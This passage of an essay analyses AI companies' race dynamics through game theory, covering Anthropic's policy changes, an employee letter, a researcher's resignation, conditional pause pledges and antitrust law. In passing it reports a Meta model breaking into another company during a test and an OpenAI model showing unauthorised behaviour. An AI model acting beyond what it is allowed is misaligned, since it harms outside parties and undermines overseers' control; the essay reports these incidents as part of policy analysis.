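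Many Americans also doubt that anyone else will act. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two thirds expected government policy to fail to ensure appropriate use. A 58-year-old truck driver told the AP that he worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks, mentioned the film *Terminator*, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He is almost exactly right about his own influence. Warning him again wouldn't change that, but he might vote for a rule that applied to everyone.

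## AI company employees and companies that would slow down if others did

The people who build AI have far more influence over it than a truck driver does, but many of them also say they can't slow it down alone. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter saying so, and some of their chief executives have since said similar things. This claim is convenient for them, so it matters whether they would slow down if their competitors did.

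### Two games

Suppose two companies can each be careful or race. The tables show how well one of them does, on an invented scale where higher is better. The same numbers apply to the other company.

Economists call the first game the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| The company's choice | The other is careful | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each company gets one point more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Trust doesn't help, because a company that is sure its competitor will be careful still gains the same one point by racing.

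In the Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone, two of the numbers change places:

| The company's choice | The other is careful | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Suppose a company would rather be careful if its competitor is too, and races only because it fears being left behind. Two such companies may still race if neither trusts the other.

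Which game a real company is in depends on how much it would gain by beating a careful competitor. The founder in the previous section stood to make $50 million from a step whose added risk cost him $10 million, so he would take it even if his competitor held back. If the step would earn him only $5 million, he would rather they both held back. But an outsider who sees two companies racing can't tell which game they are in, since companies race in both.

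### What makes cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were affiliated with OpenAI, argues that companies have weaker incentives to make AI safe than to make other products safe. In most industries, customers pay more for safe products, courts award damages, and regulators impose fines. With AI, customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to worry more about a global catastrophe than about a disaster just large enough to bankrupt it.

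Competition weakens these reasons further. If coming first is worth much more than coming second, a company that cuts its testing gets ahead, and the others cut theirs to catch up. They finish in much the same order as before, but with more dangerous systems. Drug companies are in a hurry too, but regulators and courts stop them from cutting safety below a certain level. The argument depends on an advantage to being first, and Askell and colleagues admit that companies that enter a market later often do better.

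They say a company should be careful if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where p is the chance that the other company will be careful. The letters a and b are what a careful company gets if the other is careful or races, and c and d are what a racing company gets in the same two cases. In the Stag Hunt table, this means that p has to be above 50%. Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely. One is a higher p, or more trust. The other four change how much trust a company needs:

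| Change to the Stag Hunt | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Being careful together pays 6 instead of 4 | 25% |
| Being careful alone pays 0.5 instead of 0 | 33% |
| Racing against a careful competitor pays 1 instead of 3 | 25% |
| Racing each other pays 0.5 instead of 1 | 33% |

These small changes to the payoffs don't have to come from goodwill. A regulator could solve even the Prisoner's Dilemma by fining each company two points for racing, because each would then do better by being careful, whatever the other did.

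Companies that deal with each other for years can also reward each other's caution and punish each other's recklessness, which makes a Prisoner's Dilemma more like a Stag Hunt. A sudden leap in AI could remove this incentive, since a company that expects to win outright has no reason to fear later punishment. Self-regulation has worked in some industries, but Askell and colleagues note that the US nuclear industry's inspection scheme has a better reputation than the chemical industry's. One likely reason is that a government regulator can punish nuclear operators who ignore the inspectors.

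### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reducing catastrophic risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, which could have meant pausing alone. Anthropic then dropped this commitment, saying the change was "driven by a collective action problem". It argued that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

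In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, a GiveWell co-founder who now works at Anthropic, pointed out that under its old promise the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The research group GovAI thought it better to be honest about this than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow in practice. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would make each of them less likely to trust the rest.

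A company that would race no matter what could have given the same explanation as one that would gladly stop if the others did. Anthropic's statement in June was more informative. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, by the antitrust researcher Felstead (2026), reports that Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company in a Stag Hunt would give that answer. However, Anthropic didn't promise to do this, and it was unlikely to have to, because nobody had a system for verifying a pause.

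OpenAI took a different position that week. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted democratic governments to make the rules and didn't think any one company should decide the pace of AI. In 2018, though, OpenAI had made its own conditional promise. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. A company can avoid keeping such a promise by deciding that no competitor is safety-conscious enough.

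### The July letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The statement didn't ask for a pause or commit its signatories to any action. It was published with 1,171 signatures, and the total soon passed 1,200.

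Most of them risked little by signing. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed. Employees of either company who signed were therefore agreeing with their bosses. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that Meta declined to comment and that Google didn't immediately respond, so employees there may have taken more of a risk. But some of their senior colleagues also signed, including the chief scientist of Meta's AI division and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

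The signatories also disagreed with each other. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a Google employee who thought deliberately controlling the pace might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praises the wording for letting people sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or whether to slow down now. The signatures therefore show that many employees want the option of a slowdown, but fewer might accept an actual one, especially if it cost them money.

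A statement can change what companies do in a Stag Hunt even if it doesn't change anyone's costs or profits. Suppose each of the two companies in the table thinks there is a 40% chance that the other would be careful. Both would then race, but if a letter raises that chance to 60%, both should be careful. Such a letter would make no difference in a Prisoner's Dilemma. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed the letter because it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate.

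There are also selfish reasons to support the letter. If every company slows down equally, the leading companies keep their lead. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. The US government had also begun to interfere. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Some executives may have hoped that an international system would be more predictable.

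### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September after four months, two months before he would have been entitled to any of his shares. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He called for more coordination between companies and perhaps a temporary pause in making models more capable, but he left without waiting for anyone else to act.

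If the shares would have been worth, say, $1 million, then at $10 per micromort, leaving would have been worthwhile for his own safety only if it cut his risk of death by 100,000 micromorts, or ten percentage points. No single resignation could plausibly do that. But if his warning averted one microdoom, the loss would be worth it as long as he valued a stranger's life at about 1/80,000 of his own or more. So his decision makes sense if he was even a little altruistic. A purely selfish person would have had almost no reason to make it, unless he wanted attention for his post, which drew more than 125 million views.

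He could have waited two months, collected the shares and then issued the same warning. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had presumably kept their stock. Leaving early made him more believable, because he no longer gained anything from exaggerating how powerful Anthropic's technology was. How much money he had given up became clearer on 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, shortly after his would have vested. He kept his OpenAI shares, however, so he still has money at stake in the race.

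Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed, and he may think he can reduce the risk more from inside the company, or he may like his job. His staying doesn't show which, though few employees would say such a thing about their employer in public.

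### From evaluators to a six-week delay

The same month, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so the evaluators could check whether it followed its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step and made the other two depend on other companies and governments.

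Altman promised that OpenAI would let evaluators in too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, answered "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this is not a policy. Altman's promise risks more than Musk's reply, because evaluators can embarrass a company. It also fits Amodei's theory that good practices spread through competition. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in the same practices. If he is right, a company that is careful when others aren't loses less than it seems, because its practices attract staff.

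By late November Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. But in December thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies weren't giving evaluators everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. A company that shares less than it promised may still be better than one that shares nothing. But evaluators are mainly useful for showing competitors that a company is keeping its word, and they can't do that for work they aren't allowed to see.

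Meta has been less willing to join in. It didn't endorse the July letter, although its chief AI scientist signed. Meta has had accidents similar to those at the other companies. Its Muse model broke into another company during a test in August, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Such accidents won't necessarily make a company want to slow down, particularly if a slowdown would keep it behind its competitors.

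On 30 November Anthropic went further on its own than its February policy would suggest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also makes proposals for a law, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and paused the general release of new advanced models. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but its researchers had raised concerns about the model's unauthorised behaviour, and releasing it could have harmed the company as well as the public.

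Amodei called Anthropic's delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He said that a few months often separate the leading US companies, so a six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, perhaps because investors thought a serious accident would cost the company more than a short delay. Anthropic accepted some commercial risk without waiting for anyone else, which weakens the claim that no company can afford to slow down alone, although it hasn't shown that a company could afford to stop for a year.

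Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. thezvi would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states but not his other two reasons. If those two are enough for him to oppose it, he is in a Stag Hunt over slowing down, but not over stopping.

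### How a conditional pledge changes one person's choice

Hassabis said at Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every other big company joined, but this did not commit him to anything. A binding version would take effect only once enough others had signed.

Suppose 1,000 employees each add ten microdooms by working on more powerful AI. If one of them stops, she protects herself from ten micromorts, which is worth $100 to her, and her employer may replace her. If all 1,000 stop and nobody can replace them, they avert 10,000 microdooms, or one percentage point of risk. That is worth $100,000 to each of them, even if they care only about themselves.

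Now suppose the 1,000 employees can sign a pledge to stop that binds them only if all of them sign. If somebody refuses, the others lose nothing by having signed. If everybody else has signed, the last person's signature decides whether all 1,000 stop, so it is worth $100,000 to her instead of $100. A selfish employee should therefore sign if stopping would cost her less than $100,000. Someone with $1 million in shares at stake would still refuse unless she also cared about other people, and her refusal would release everyone else.

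Lowering the required number of signers to 900 removes that veto, but it brings back free riding. If 950 people are willing to sign, any one of them can keep her job and still enjoy the extra safety, because the pledge will take effect without her, but the pledge fails if more than 50 of them reason that way.

For two companies, a conditional pledge removes the danger of being careful alone. Suppose each thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other will sign. In the Stag Hunt, signing gives

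10% × 4 + 90% × 1 = 1.3,

compared with 1 for refusing, since both companies race unless both sign. Being careful without any such condition would give only 0.4. Signing is even worthwhile in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it gives 1.2, as long as both companies have to keep their word.

### Cheating, outsiders and the law

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a company that signs an agreement and then secretly races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If the other company catches it and starts racing too, it gets 1, so cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is above one in three. In the Stag Hunt, a company doesn't want to cheat an honest partner, but it still has to know that the partner is honest. Felstead adds that a credible pause would need agreed rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. A 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause had no such rules. Tens of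 thousands of people signed it, but no company paused.

Companies that don't sign limit how long the others can slow down. Mathur reports that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If US companies halve their speed and Chinese companies keep theirs, a six-month lead lasts a year, in which the US companies do six months' worth of work. That gives them six extra months, and a 12-month lead would give them 12. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. To get more than a year, he needs Chinese companies to slow down as well, either by agreement or because they can't get enough chips. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on selling Chinese companies advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

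Antitrust law may also forbid the agreement. US courts normally treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever their reasons. Felstead explains that a company may pause on its own, but that the features that make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also prove an illegal agreement. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' defense of a ban on competitive bidding, which was that price competition endangered the public. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that people inside AI companies worry about this, and that Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation they allow.

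Companies could reduce the legal risk by each signing a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test their models and tell them when to stop. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, though a court might still see it as a deal between competitors. A law that required every developer to stop at certain thresholds would mostly solve the problem, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring. It would also bind American companies that would never have signed a pledge, though it wouldn't bind Chinese companies.
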